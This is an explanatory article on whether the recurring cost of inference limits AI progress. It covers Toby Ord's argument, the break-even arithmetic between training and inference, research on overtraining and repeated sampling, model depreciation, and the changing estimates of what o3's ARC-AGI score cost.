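# Recurring inference costs and one-time training costs: how far the price of each use limits AI progress

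## What inference scaling is, and the argument that its costs recur

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, cost money both to train and to run. During training, a developer adjusts the model's many internal numbers until it predicts text well and follows instructions. Running the trained model to answer questions or carry out work is called inference. Spending more on either training or inference tends to give better results. Inference scaling means using more computation on each task to get better results from a model.

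A developer pays to train a model once, but somebody has to pay for inference every time the model is used. Toby Ord, a philosopher and senior researcher at Oxford University, has argued since early 2025 that this difference limits what inference scaling can achieve. Abilities gained through inference scaling may be too expensive for most work at first, and so may take years to spread.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text, and after each guess the training program adjusts the model to make the right word slightly more likely. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Since 2024 it has also included a great deal of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from the attempts that succeed. For several years developers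 improved their models mainly by enlarging pre-training. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pre-training as the one before, according to Ord in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). In late 2024 press reports suggested that still larger runs were giving disappointing gains, and attention moved to inference.

### Tokens, prices and the cost of a task

Models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a 750-word letter is roughly 1,000 tokens. Businesses that build on a model usually pay by the token, at a higher rate for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which they supply. OpenAI's price list has a separate rate for cached input, which is text that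 the system can reuse from an earlier request. Reasoning models also write tokens the user never sees as they work towards an answer. OpenAI bills these as output, so a customer can be charged for many pages of text when the visible reply is only two lines.

In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20 after an 80% cut, according to CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026). The cost per task is the whole inference bill for one piece of work, which may take many calls to the model, and it depends as much on the number of tokens used as on the price per token. Suppose Opus 5.5 solves a problem in 20,000 output tokens and Luna needs 500,000 (both counts are invented). Ignoring input tokens, the Opus solution costs 40 cents and the Luna solution 60 cents, although Luna's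 price per output token is about a seventeenth of Opus's.

The price per token and the cost per task can also move in opposite directions over time. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported data from the payments company Ramp showing that the effective price firms paid for tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, pointed out that no single price covers the whole market, but two public indexes of token prices both showed declines. If a firm's tasks came to need three times as many tokens over the same months, its cost per task would have risen 77% despite the 41% drop in price.

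### Ways to spend more on a task

The most direct way to spend more on inference is to let the model reason for longer. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, writes out a chain of thought before it answers. It breaks the problem into steps, corrects mistakes and tries another approach when one fails. An ordinary model cannot do this for long, because its text loses coherence as it grows. Ord said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that each tenfold increase in the length of the chain of thought takes a lot of further reinforcement learning to keep the model on topic.

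A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem and select among the results. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, gives figures for the AIME, a 15-problem mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. Developers use the exam as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing models. o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. More attempts also helped a version of o1 that OpenAI had trained further for programming contests. On the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, that model scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. Selection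 works best where candidate answers are easy to check, as when a program can be run against tests.

Search is more elaborate, since the system explores partial solutions and uses more computation on the promising ones. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, Forethought, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2017. Its neural network takes a board position and estimates which moves a skilled player would choose and who is likely to win. Before each move, a search procedure calls the network thousands of times to examine possible moves and countermoves. The trained network had a rating of 3,055 without search, roughly that of a human professional, and an estimated 5,185 with it. The best human players at the time were rated in the low 3,000s.

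Much of the inference spending on practical work now goes to agents. An agent is a model with tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, and a program that runs the model in a loop. At each step, the model takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. Each step requires another call to the model, and the input usually includes the record of earlier steps, so long tasks use up tokens quickly.

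The usual measure of agents' progress is the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times human experts on a collection of tasks, runs the agent several times on each, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the humans needed. In that paper, OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

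A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are those of someone new to the project. By May 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. More important for the question of cost, the headline time horizon is meant to show the best performance a model can reach, whatever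 the run costs.

### Where the argument came from

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two plots of the model's accuracy on the AIME, one against the amount of computing used in its reinforcement learning and the other against the amount used while answering. The points rose in a fairly straight line in both plots. OpenAI presented this as evidence that performance "smoothly improves" with both kinds of computing.

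Ord's first essay on the subject, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), appeared on 21 January and pointed out that the chart's horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal distance along it stood for a multiplication of the computing used. A straight line on such a chart means that costs must grow exponentially to keep performance rising at a steady rate. In a second essay, on AI governance, published on 13 February, Ord considered what would change if developers went on improving their systems mainly through inference scaling. Much of the answer depended on who pays for the extra computing and how often. Ord developed the argument in several more pieces that year.

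Ord compares training and inference to two ways an employer can improve the reports an employee writes for clients. Training corresponds to more education (high school, then an undergraduate degree, then perhaps graduate school), which improves what the employee can produce straight off. Inference corresponds to more time on each report, 100 or 1,000 minutes instead of ten, which leaves room for second drafts and corrections. The education is finished before the first report and benefits all of them, while the extra time is needed again for every report.

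### The premises and the conclusions

The argument has four premises.

1. Users pay for gains from inference on every use. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 learned to make productive use of reasoning up to 30 times as long as before, and reasoning at that length costs 30 times as much each time, as Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), observed. More customers do not dilute this expense, because each of them brings it again. In Ord's phrase, such costs "can't be made up in volume".

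2. Developers pay for gains from training once and spread the cost over all uses. Accountants call this amortisation. An extra $100 million of training comes to ten cents a use over a billion uses and to one cent over ten billion. Ord adds a qualification: more pre-training usually goes with a larger model, which costs somewhat more to run. Even so, there is a number of uses, the break-even volume, above which extra training is cheaper than extra inference for the same result.

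3. Returns to inference are logarithmic, meaning that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the spending by the same factor. On Ord's reading of the o1 chart, raising the AIME score from about 20% to about 80% took 100 times as much inference.

4. Much recent progress came from inference. Comparing Sonnet 3.7 with the model he takes to be its base, Ord attributes between 63% and 92% of the improvement on three benchmarks to longer reasoning, and the remainder to reinforcement learning having made the model better at any given length. Ord also holds that pre-training has stalled and that reinforcement learning is close to the point where further scaling costs too much, which would leave inference as the main thing still to scale.

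Ord first concludes from these premises that the newest capabilities become more expensive to use. If developers reach each new level of performance largely through inference, and each step multiplies the inference required, then the cost per task of the best system at its release (the frontier cost) rises with each step, and a larger market does not lower it. In an example Ord gave to 80,000 Hours, a transformative AI system lies two GPT-sized jumps beyond GPT-4, each a hundredfold increase in computing. If inference has to supply those jumps because pre-training cannot, and if we make the simple assumption that the two kinds of computing substitute equally for each other, every run costs 10,000 times as much. A system that would have cost $1 an hour would instead cost $10,000 an hour.

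The second conclusion is that businesses adopt a capability later than laboratories demonstrate it. A laboratory can afford to run an expensive system a few hundred times to publish a score, but a business compares the bill with what the work is worth, or with what a person would charge for it. The January essay's example is the early version of o3 that OpenAI tested on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people. In its most expensive setting, o3 cost about $3,000 a puzzle, for work that an untrained person would do for $3. Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). If the cost of reaching these horizons rises faster than the horizons do, the trend becomes something like Formula 1 racing, "showing what is possible, but not what is practical", and the everyday use of agents falls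 further behind it.

This argument is compatible with any particular capability getting cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the fixed-capability cost, the lowest cost at a given date of reaching a set level of performance, has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Ord expects such declines to continue for some time, though not forever, and includes them in his account of adoption. In his example, a system that starts at $10,000 an hour drops to $5,000, then to $2,000 and $1,000, and new groups of users find it worth buying at each price. How quickly a new capability enters the economy then depends much more on how fast its price falls than on when a company announces it.

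The argument also applies only to inference that happens when somebody uses the finished model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes this from inference during training. A developer can run a model at great length to produce unusually good answers, then train a new model to give answers of that quality directly. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, repeatedly training its network to predict the results of its own search. The developer pays for that inference once, like any other part of training, and where the method works, users get at least some of the improvement without the longer reasoning.

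## When more training is cheaper than more inference

Whether further training or longer reasoning is the cheaper way to get better answers depends on how many queries a model will handle. Over its whole life, a model costs its training bill plus the inference cost of each use multiplied by the number of uses. Extra training raises the first amount and lowers the second, and the two options cost the same at

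break-even volume = extra training cost ÷ saving per use.

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, derive this formula for a small model with a long training run and a larger model with a shorter one. They require the two models to perform equally well, because otherwise part of the saving would come from accepting a worse product.

Suppose a developer can spend another $100 million on training and then answer each query for $0.02, or skip the extra training and get equally good answers from longer reasoning at $0.20 a query. The extra training saves $0.18 per query, so it is cheaper overall only if the model answers more than about 556 million queries ($100 million divided by $0.18).

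If $100 million of extra training lowers the inference cost by $0.18 per query, an assistant that answers 100 million queries a day recovers that cost in six days and saves its developer about $6.6 billion on inference over a full year. For a specialist tool that chemists use a million times a year, the saving is $180,000 a year, so recovering the cost takes 556 years. To repay the $100 million within three years, the extra training would have to save more than $33 per use. However, many specialist tools run on a general-purpose model. The payback time then depends on the number of queries from all of that model's customers, provided they benefit from the extra training too.

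The example also assumes that every query needs the longer reasoning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that a developer can reserve extra inference for hard or valuable queries and answer the easy ones quickly. If only one query in twenty needs the $0.20 reasoning, the average saving drops from 18 cents to 0.9 cents, and the break-even volume rises to 11 billion queries, which the assistant now takes 111 days to reach. Reusing stored answers also raises the break-even volume, since the company pays for the inference behind each one only once.

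Developers also have to decide how much to train a model before they know how much it will be used. Zhao and Ren show that, with fixed unit costs, the average saving depends only on the average number of uses, while the chance of saving money depends on the whole distribution of possible demand. Suppose the model in the example has a 10% chance of 10 billion uses and a 90% chance of 100 million. Expected demand is then 1.09 billion uses, almost twice the break-even volume. The extra training saves $96 million on average, but there is a 90% chance that it loses $82 million. A company with many products can bear that risk more easily than a start-up with one.

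### The exchange rate between training and inference

Researchers usually express the tradeoff between training and inference in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, collected evidence on several techniques that trade one kind of computing for the other at constant performance. The table converts their estimates, as given in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, into ordinary multiples.

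| Technique | Largest change in training | Largest change in inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Tree search, as in game-playing programs | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Pruning (removing the less useful parts of a network) | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Repeated attempts with cheap checking | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Repeated attempts with expensive checking | 10-fold | 28-fold |

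As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that each technique could cut either training or inference compute about tenfold by increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. They had no estimate for chain of thought, which has since become the main way to use more compute at inference.

Ord proposed a similar rule in his Forethought essay on governance:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

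A tenfold increase in inference is thus worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, so replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training takes about 27 times as much inference. The 0.7 is within a range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord took from Villalobos and Atkinson and from a 2021 paper by Jones. Across that range, the replacement takes between 10 and 100 times as much inference. Small differences in the exchange rate matter a great deal when inference replaces several orders of magnitude of training. In Ord's example, a system costing $10,000 an hour replaced four orders of magnitude of training at a rate of one to one. At 0.7, it would need about 5.7 orders of magnitude of inference and cost roughly $500,000 an hour.

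Ord warned against relying too heavily on the formula, partly because the benefit of inference varies by task and users can adjust how much they use to suit each one.

More recent data, which include reasoning models, give a similar rate. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared groups of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but those token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in inference computing is probably smaller still, because models with less training tend to be smaller and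 so use less computing per token. The comparison also mixes models of different ages and designs, so it gives only a rough estimate.

The rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with about nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents.

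### Erdil's case for equal spending

In the Epoch AI essay, Ege Erdil used the exchange rate to argue that developers should spend similar amounts of computing on training and inference. Suppose the rate is one to one, and a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference. Ten times as much training would let the developer cut inference to a tenth, with no change for users, and total computing would fall from 101 zettaFLOP to 20. Another tenfold increase in training, with the matching cut in inference, would bring the total back up to 101.

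The argument also works at other exchange rates. If β orders of magnitude of extra training compute save α orders of magnitude of inference compute, total compute is lowest when α/(α + β) of it goes to training and β/(α + β) to inference. A very small shift that raises training compute by β percent lowers inference compute by α percent. If the amount added differs from the amount saved, the developer can reduce the total by shifting one way or the other. The two amounts must therefore be equal at the minimum, which means that β times training compute equals α times inference compute.

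Erdil gives an example in which one order of magnitude of training compute replaces two of inference compute, and the developer has 300 zettaFLOP in total. If that compute is split evenly, a modest shift towards training reduces the total needed for the same performance to 283 zettaFLOP. If the split is already 200 for training and 100 for inference, which is optimal under the formula, the same shift raises the total to 315.

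With Ord's 0.7, the formula gives 59% for training and 41% for inference. One budget would be ten times the other only if the exchange rate were at least ten to one in one direction, and Erdil saw no evidence of a rate that lopsided. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025, about $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, are close to the 59–41 split, though one year at a fast-growing company is a weak test.

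By Erdil's argument, more customers make it worthwhile to train the model further so that it needs less reasoning, which complicates Ord's remark that inference costs "can't be made up in volume". If the 0.7 rule holds and the developer always chooses the cheapest split between training and inference, a market ten times as large justifies about 2.6 times as much training, and each use needs about a quarter as much inference for the same performance.

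This works only while further training can still reduce inference at roughly the old rate. Ord, who thinks training is running out of room to scale, doubts that it can. Erdil thought his own conclusion would most plausibly be wrong if the known trade-offs failed, since inference would be the dominant cost for a developer that had used up every method of saving on it. A later Epoch AI essay on the economics of training a model once and deploying many copies estimates that the trade-off usually holds over a few orders of magnitude, even when developers combine several methods. That range leaves plenty of room to adjust the cost of an existing capability, but it may well not be enough for a capability that would require four or five orders of magnitude of extra inference.

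### Smaller models with longer training

Developers already make one version of this trade on a large scale. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Processing one token takes about six FLOP per parameter during training and two during inference, so a model with half as many parameters takes about half as much computing to run. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the best way to use a fixed training budget is to train on roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to test it. It doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards.

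Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added that cost. Their method fixes the quality of the model and looks for the size that minimises

6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × inference tokens.

If users will run 2 trillion tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model, the developer can match its quality with 17% less total computing by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. The adjustment is slight at lower volumes. A developer who wants the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and expects 100 billion tokens of use does best to train a 6-billion-parameter model on 1.18 times as much data.

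The case for smaller models is stronger when measured in money than in computing, because generating text one token at a time leaves most of a chip's capacity idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their theoretical speed in training but only 1% when generating text. At 2 trillion tokens of use, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model needs only 1.3% more computing than the equally good model that needs the least, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

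Overtraining means training a model well past the Chinchilla ratio. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, a ratio Zhao and Ren put at about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to their Chinchilla-optimal size.

It is less clear how far developers can take this. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that more data kept helping, even at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest. But each further improvement took exponentially more tokens, and the usual formulas overestimated the gains from very long training. Ruiloba Portilla also cites Huang and colleagues, who found that below a certain size a model cannot learn rare and complex tasks however much data it is trained on, because common tasks use up its capacity.

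### Planning training around many attempts

Sardana and colleagues assumed that the model answers each question once. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how a developer should train a model that will make many attempts at each question. They extended the Chinchilla formula with a term for the number of attempts:

predicted loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

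Loss measures error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and k is the number of attempts. E is the error that remains however large N, D and k become, and the remaining letters are constants that the researchers fit to data. The developer chooses N, D and k to minimise the loss while keeping 6ND within the training budget and 2Nk within the inference budget for each token of an answer. Halving the size of the model therefore allows twice as many attempts within the same inference budget.

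A second version of the method predicts how often at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Applying this formula to a model's average success rate would exaggerate the benefit of more attempts, because they help little on questions the model is nearly certain to get right or wrong. Roberts and colleagues therefore modelled the spread of difficulty across questions.

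They fitted both versions to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, and tested them on eight simple tasks. Both versions recommended much smaller models and much longer training than the Chinchilla rule does. They then compared actual models under equal budgets. Under the inference budget, a 901-million-parameter model got one attempt per question and a 37-million-parameter model got 27. The best overtrained model won on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9%, and the best model from the Chinchilla range, with 455 million parameters, scored 27.3%. On a set of arithmetic reasoning questions, the scores were 57.9% and 18.4%. Some of the other wins mean little, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on an easy science test.

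Overtrained models are harder to adapt in post-training, which reduced the recommended amount of overtraining but did not remove its benefit. After further training on science exam questions, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% and the comparison model scored 57.6%.

These models are tiny by commercial standards, and the scoring counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes a perfect checker that costs nothing. The experiments did not cover long chains of thought. The formula also leaves out the number of users, so it cannot be used to calculate a break-even volume. It does give a reason to train for longer that does not depend on a large market, because a smaller model makes each attempt cheaper when a task needs many. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) reaches a related result in a simplified mathematical model, where training also makes additional attempts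 more productive. In that model, the best policy is to keep investing in training until this effect levels off.

### How long a model has to repay its training

A model may not stay in demand long enough to reach its break-even volume. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from almost every major company. It followed 62 frontier versions, those in the top tenth for capability at launch. Counting from the fourth week after launch, the median version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and three-quarters within 20. After a year it had about 4% of that share left. Newer models from rival companies took around four-fifths of the lost share.

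Companies keep serving old models for longer than this, with a median of 16 months. They typically issue the final retirement notice 11 months after release, when a version has already earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on the platform.

The fall in dollars is smaller. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than before. But the platform's revenue grew faster than that of the largest developers. Using the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue instead, Zhang and colleagues estimate a drop of 67 to 78%.

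The shorter a model's life, the more queries it needs each day to justify extra training. In the earlier example, the extra $100 million of training pays for itself after 556 million queries. That takes about 300,000 queries a day over five years of steady use, or 1.1 million a day over 16 months. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, in a market that is not growing, a version's lifetime revenue is worth only 0.40 years of revenue at its fourth-week rate, after discounting future income at 10% a year. If queries follow the same path as revenue, the model needs 3.8 million a day in its fourth week. In a market that grows about 4.5-fold a year, it needs 2.3 million.

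A product with a million queries a day falls between these cases. The extra training would save it about $330 million over five years of steady use. On the no-growth estimate, it would save $26 million, so longer reasoning is cheaper.

This is probably too pessimistic for some developers, for two reasons. First, OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, whereas large businesses that have tested a model inside their own systems switch more slowly. Second, some of the value of training carries over to later versions. Companies often build several versions on one pre-trained model, and they keep the data and methods they developed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a company's lead in capability fades by 40 to 50% a year, much more slowly than the revenue share of any one version. If the extra training in the example served three successive versions equally, each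 would need only a third of the queries.

A developer may also have to recover more than the cost of the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports this pattern at companies including MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese. Past spending on experiments does not affect the choice between more training and more inference, but the cost of any new research that a longer run requires is part of the extra training cost.

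Zhang and colleagues find that a complete model must reach annualised revenue of about three times its development cost within a month of launch. They assume that 60% of revenue is left after the cost of serving customers, and that the market grows at about the pace of the leading developers' sales. For training runs of $100 million to $1 billion, the required revenue is roughly $300 million to $3 billion a year. Epoch AI raised the same concern about OpenAI's GPT-5, which brought in more than it cost to run but might not last long enough to repay its development.

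Training is therefore also a recurring cost, because a developer must train each new generation of models to keep its customers. Unlike the cost of inference, however, the cost of training a generation does not grow with the number of queries. The assistant with 100 million queries a day recovers the extra $100 million spent on training in about six days, so its developer could afford to spend that much again on every release. Replacing models every few months mainly hurts products with moderate use, for which the extra training would have recovered its cost over several years but not within one.

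## Logarithmic returns and how fast costs grow

On many benchmarks, a simple formula describes the logarithmic returns to inference:

score = a + b × log10(cost),

where a is the score at a cost of $1 per task and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in cost adds. Suppose a is 50 and b is 10. The model then scores 50 for $1, 60 for $10, 70 for $100 and 80 for $1,000, so going from 50 to 80 costs 1,000 times as much. The first ten points add $9 to the cost of each task, and the last ten add $900.

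The cost of a given improvement depends on b, the number of points gained per tenfold increase in cost. Going from 50 to 80 multiplies the cost by ten if b is 30, and by a million if b is 5.

### Charts with a logarithmic cost axis

The charts that OpenAI published with o1 made this pattern look like steady progress because they plotted costs on a logarithmic axis. On such an axis, $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 are equally far apart, so the four scores in the example lie on a rising straight line. On an ordinary axis one metre long and ending at $1,000, the $10 point would be one centimetre from the left edge and the $100 point ten centimetres. The curve would rise steeply at the left, then gain its last ten points over the remaining 90 centimetres.

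In a January 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord calls these "log-x charts" and contrasts them with charts of Moore's law, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Those charts have a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes exponential growth look like a modest straight line. Log-x charts instead make gains look better than they are. Ord adds that exponentially rising costs are typical of brute force, which means repeating a basic method until it works, though some refined methods have them too.

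A logarithmic axis makes sense when budgets range from a few cents to thousands of dollars, as long as readers can see the amounts. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis of its o1 charts.

The straight line has to end, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. In the example, the formula would give a score of 110 at $1 million. If each problem has a minimum budget at which the model can solve it, and most of these minimums fall between $1 and $1,000, the model solves almost nothing with a few cents. Its score climbs as the budget moves through that range, then levels off when only a few very hard problems remain. On a chart with a logarithmic budget axis, this gives an S-curve. The formula describes only the middle of the curve, from roughly 20% to 80%, which looks straight. Nearer the top, each point costs even more than the formula predicts.

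### Comparison with repeated sampling

The crudest way to raise a model's score by spending more on inference is to run it on the same problem repeatedly and keep any answer that passes a check. Bradley Brown and colleagues tested this in their 2024 paper *Large Language Monkeys*, with up to thousands of attempts per problem on mathematics and programming benchmarks. In the Forethought essay, Ord compared their charts with OpenAI's and found the same shape, close to a straight line between scores of about 20% and 80%.

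Repeated attempts produce such a line because the problems in a benchmark vary widely in difficulty. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% with 10 attempts, 63% with 100 and nearly 100% with 1,000. Most of the improvement on any one problem therefore comes within one or two tenfold increases in attempts. Suppose the chances of success per attempt for different problems are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 in 10,000 and certainty. Each tenfold increase then lets the model solve roughly another quarter of the problems, so its score rises by about 25 points, even though it gets no better at a single attempt.

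A straight line on a log-x chart is thus weak evidence of clever reasoning. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force but could not confirm it from the chart. OpenAI's other results on the AIME mathematics exam give his guess slight support. On Ord's reading of the chart, longer reasoning raised o1's score by about 30 points per tenfold increase in computing, while ranking 1,000 attempts instead of making one raised it by only about 6 points per tenfold increase. However, the repeated attempts started from 74%, much closer to the maximum score, where any method gains less, so the comparison overstates the advantage of longer reasoning.

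### Three ways to improve the curve

A higher score may just mean that somebody spent more, so Ord argues that progress has to be judged by the whole curve of score against cost. He distinguishes three kinds of improvement.

The curve can shift to the left, making every score cheaper by the same factor. Ord estimated that the change from the preview of o1 to the full release made a given score on ARC-AGI about three times cheaper. If b is 10, a threefold saving adds about five points at a fixed budget. Ord gave such shifts little weight because costs still grow exponentially afterwards, but their importance depends on their size, and some have been very large. In April 2025 The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 21% on ARC-AGI for about five cents a task, while the older o1-pro needed about $11, or about 220 times as much, for a comparable score.

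The curve can also become steeper. Ord's example is alpha-beta pruning, a technique that lets a game-playing program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice of move. The number of positions examined still grows exponentially as the program looks further ahead, but the exponent halves, so a search that would have examined a million positions examines about a thousand. This corresponds to doubling b in the formula. Going from 50 to 80 costs 32 times as much at 20 points per tenfold increase, compared with 1,000 times as much at 10 points.

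Finally, the curve can level off at a higher score. If an older system stops improving at 40% and a new one at 80%, the new system solves problems that the older one could not solve on any budget.

Ord used a METR chart of machine-learning research tasks under different time limits to illustrate good scaling. The human experts' scores rose more steeply with extra time than those of any model on the chart. He wanted AI companies to publish similar charts that include human performance and repeated sampling alongside their models, with old and new models tested at overlapping costs.

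### What o3's score on ARC-AGI cost

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case of a high score at a very high price. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested a preview of the model in December 2024. Each puzzle in the original version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

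ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives o3's results on 100 unpublished puzzles at two settings. With six attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7%. With 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%, a gain of about 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing.

The cost of either setting is less clear, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* records ARC Prize's first figure for the smaller setting, which was $6,677 for a separate set of 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. Multiplying by 172 gives roughly $3,000 a puzzle for the larger setting. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, and Ord put the human price at $3, so the larger setting cost roughly 600 to 1,000 times as much as a person.

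In March 2025 ARC Prize noticed that the price it had used for o3 was only a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1-pro, a weaker model, and switched to the o1-pro price. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* that this raised the estimate for the larger setting to about $30,000 a puzzle. Ord (2025) pointed out in an April thread that the price had gone up tenfold, after many people had told him it would soon come down. At the new prices, o3 was barely above the trend of the o1 models, and the small difference could be due to OpenAI having trained it on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. Ord was more impressed by o3-mini, which clearly beat the trend with about a thousandth of the computing. He calculated that the larger o3 setting wrote about 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, while his ten-year-old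 solved the puzzles in about four minutes.

ARC Prize changed the estimate again in December 2025, using OpenAI's price for o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. The estimates for the two settings are now $26 and $4,560 a puzzle. All of these estimates are based on the number of tokens o3 used, multiplied by the price of some other model. OpenAI never sold the version that ARC Prize tested, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model that scored 41% at its low setting.

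### Ord's five-year forecast

Ord used the $3,000 estimate to predict when o3's score would become affordable. Epoch AI's figures suggested that each year better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold, and computing itself became about 1.4 times cheaper. Together these reduce costs about fourfold a year, or roughly 1,000-fold over five years. Ord therefore took o3's result to show what should be possible at a normal price around 2030. His best guess was that AI systems would beat 88% at human-level cost in less than six years.

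This took about 13 months. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) collects results from ARC Prize's leaderboard up to February 2026. The table compares some of these results with those of the o3 preview.

| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $3,000 at first, later $30,000, now $4,560 |
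| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | about $20 at first, later $200, now $26 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | by February 2026 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | by February 2026 | 96.0% | $7.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | by February 2026 | 84.7% | $0.17 |

Opus 4.6 beat o3's score for less than either estimate of what a person costs. At Ord's rate, $3,000 would have fallen to about $670 by then. The actual reduction was about 1,600-fold from the lowest estimate of o3's cost and 16,000-fold from the highest, so the forecast underestimated the fall whichever starting price is used. Prices have probably fallen further since. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported that the model scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, at a "negligible cost per task".

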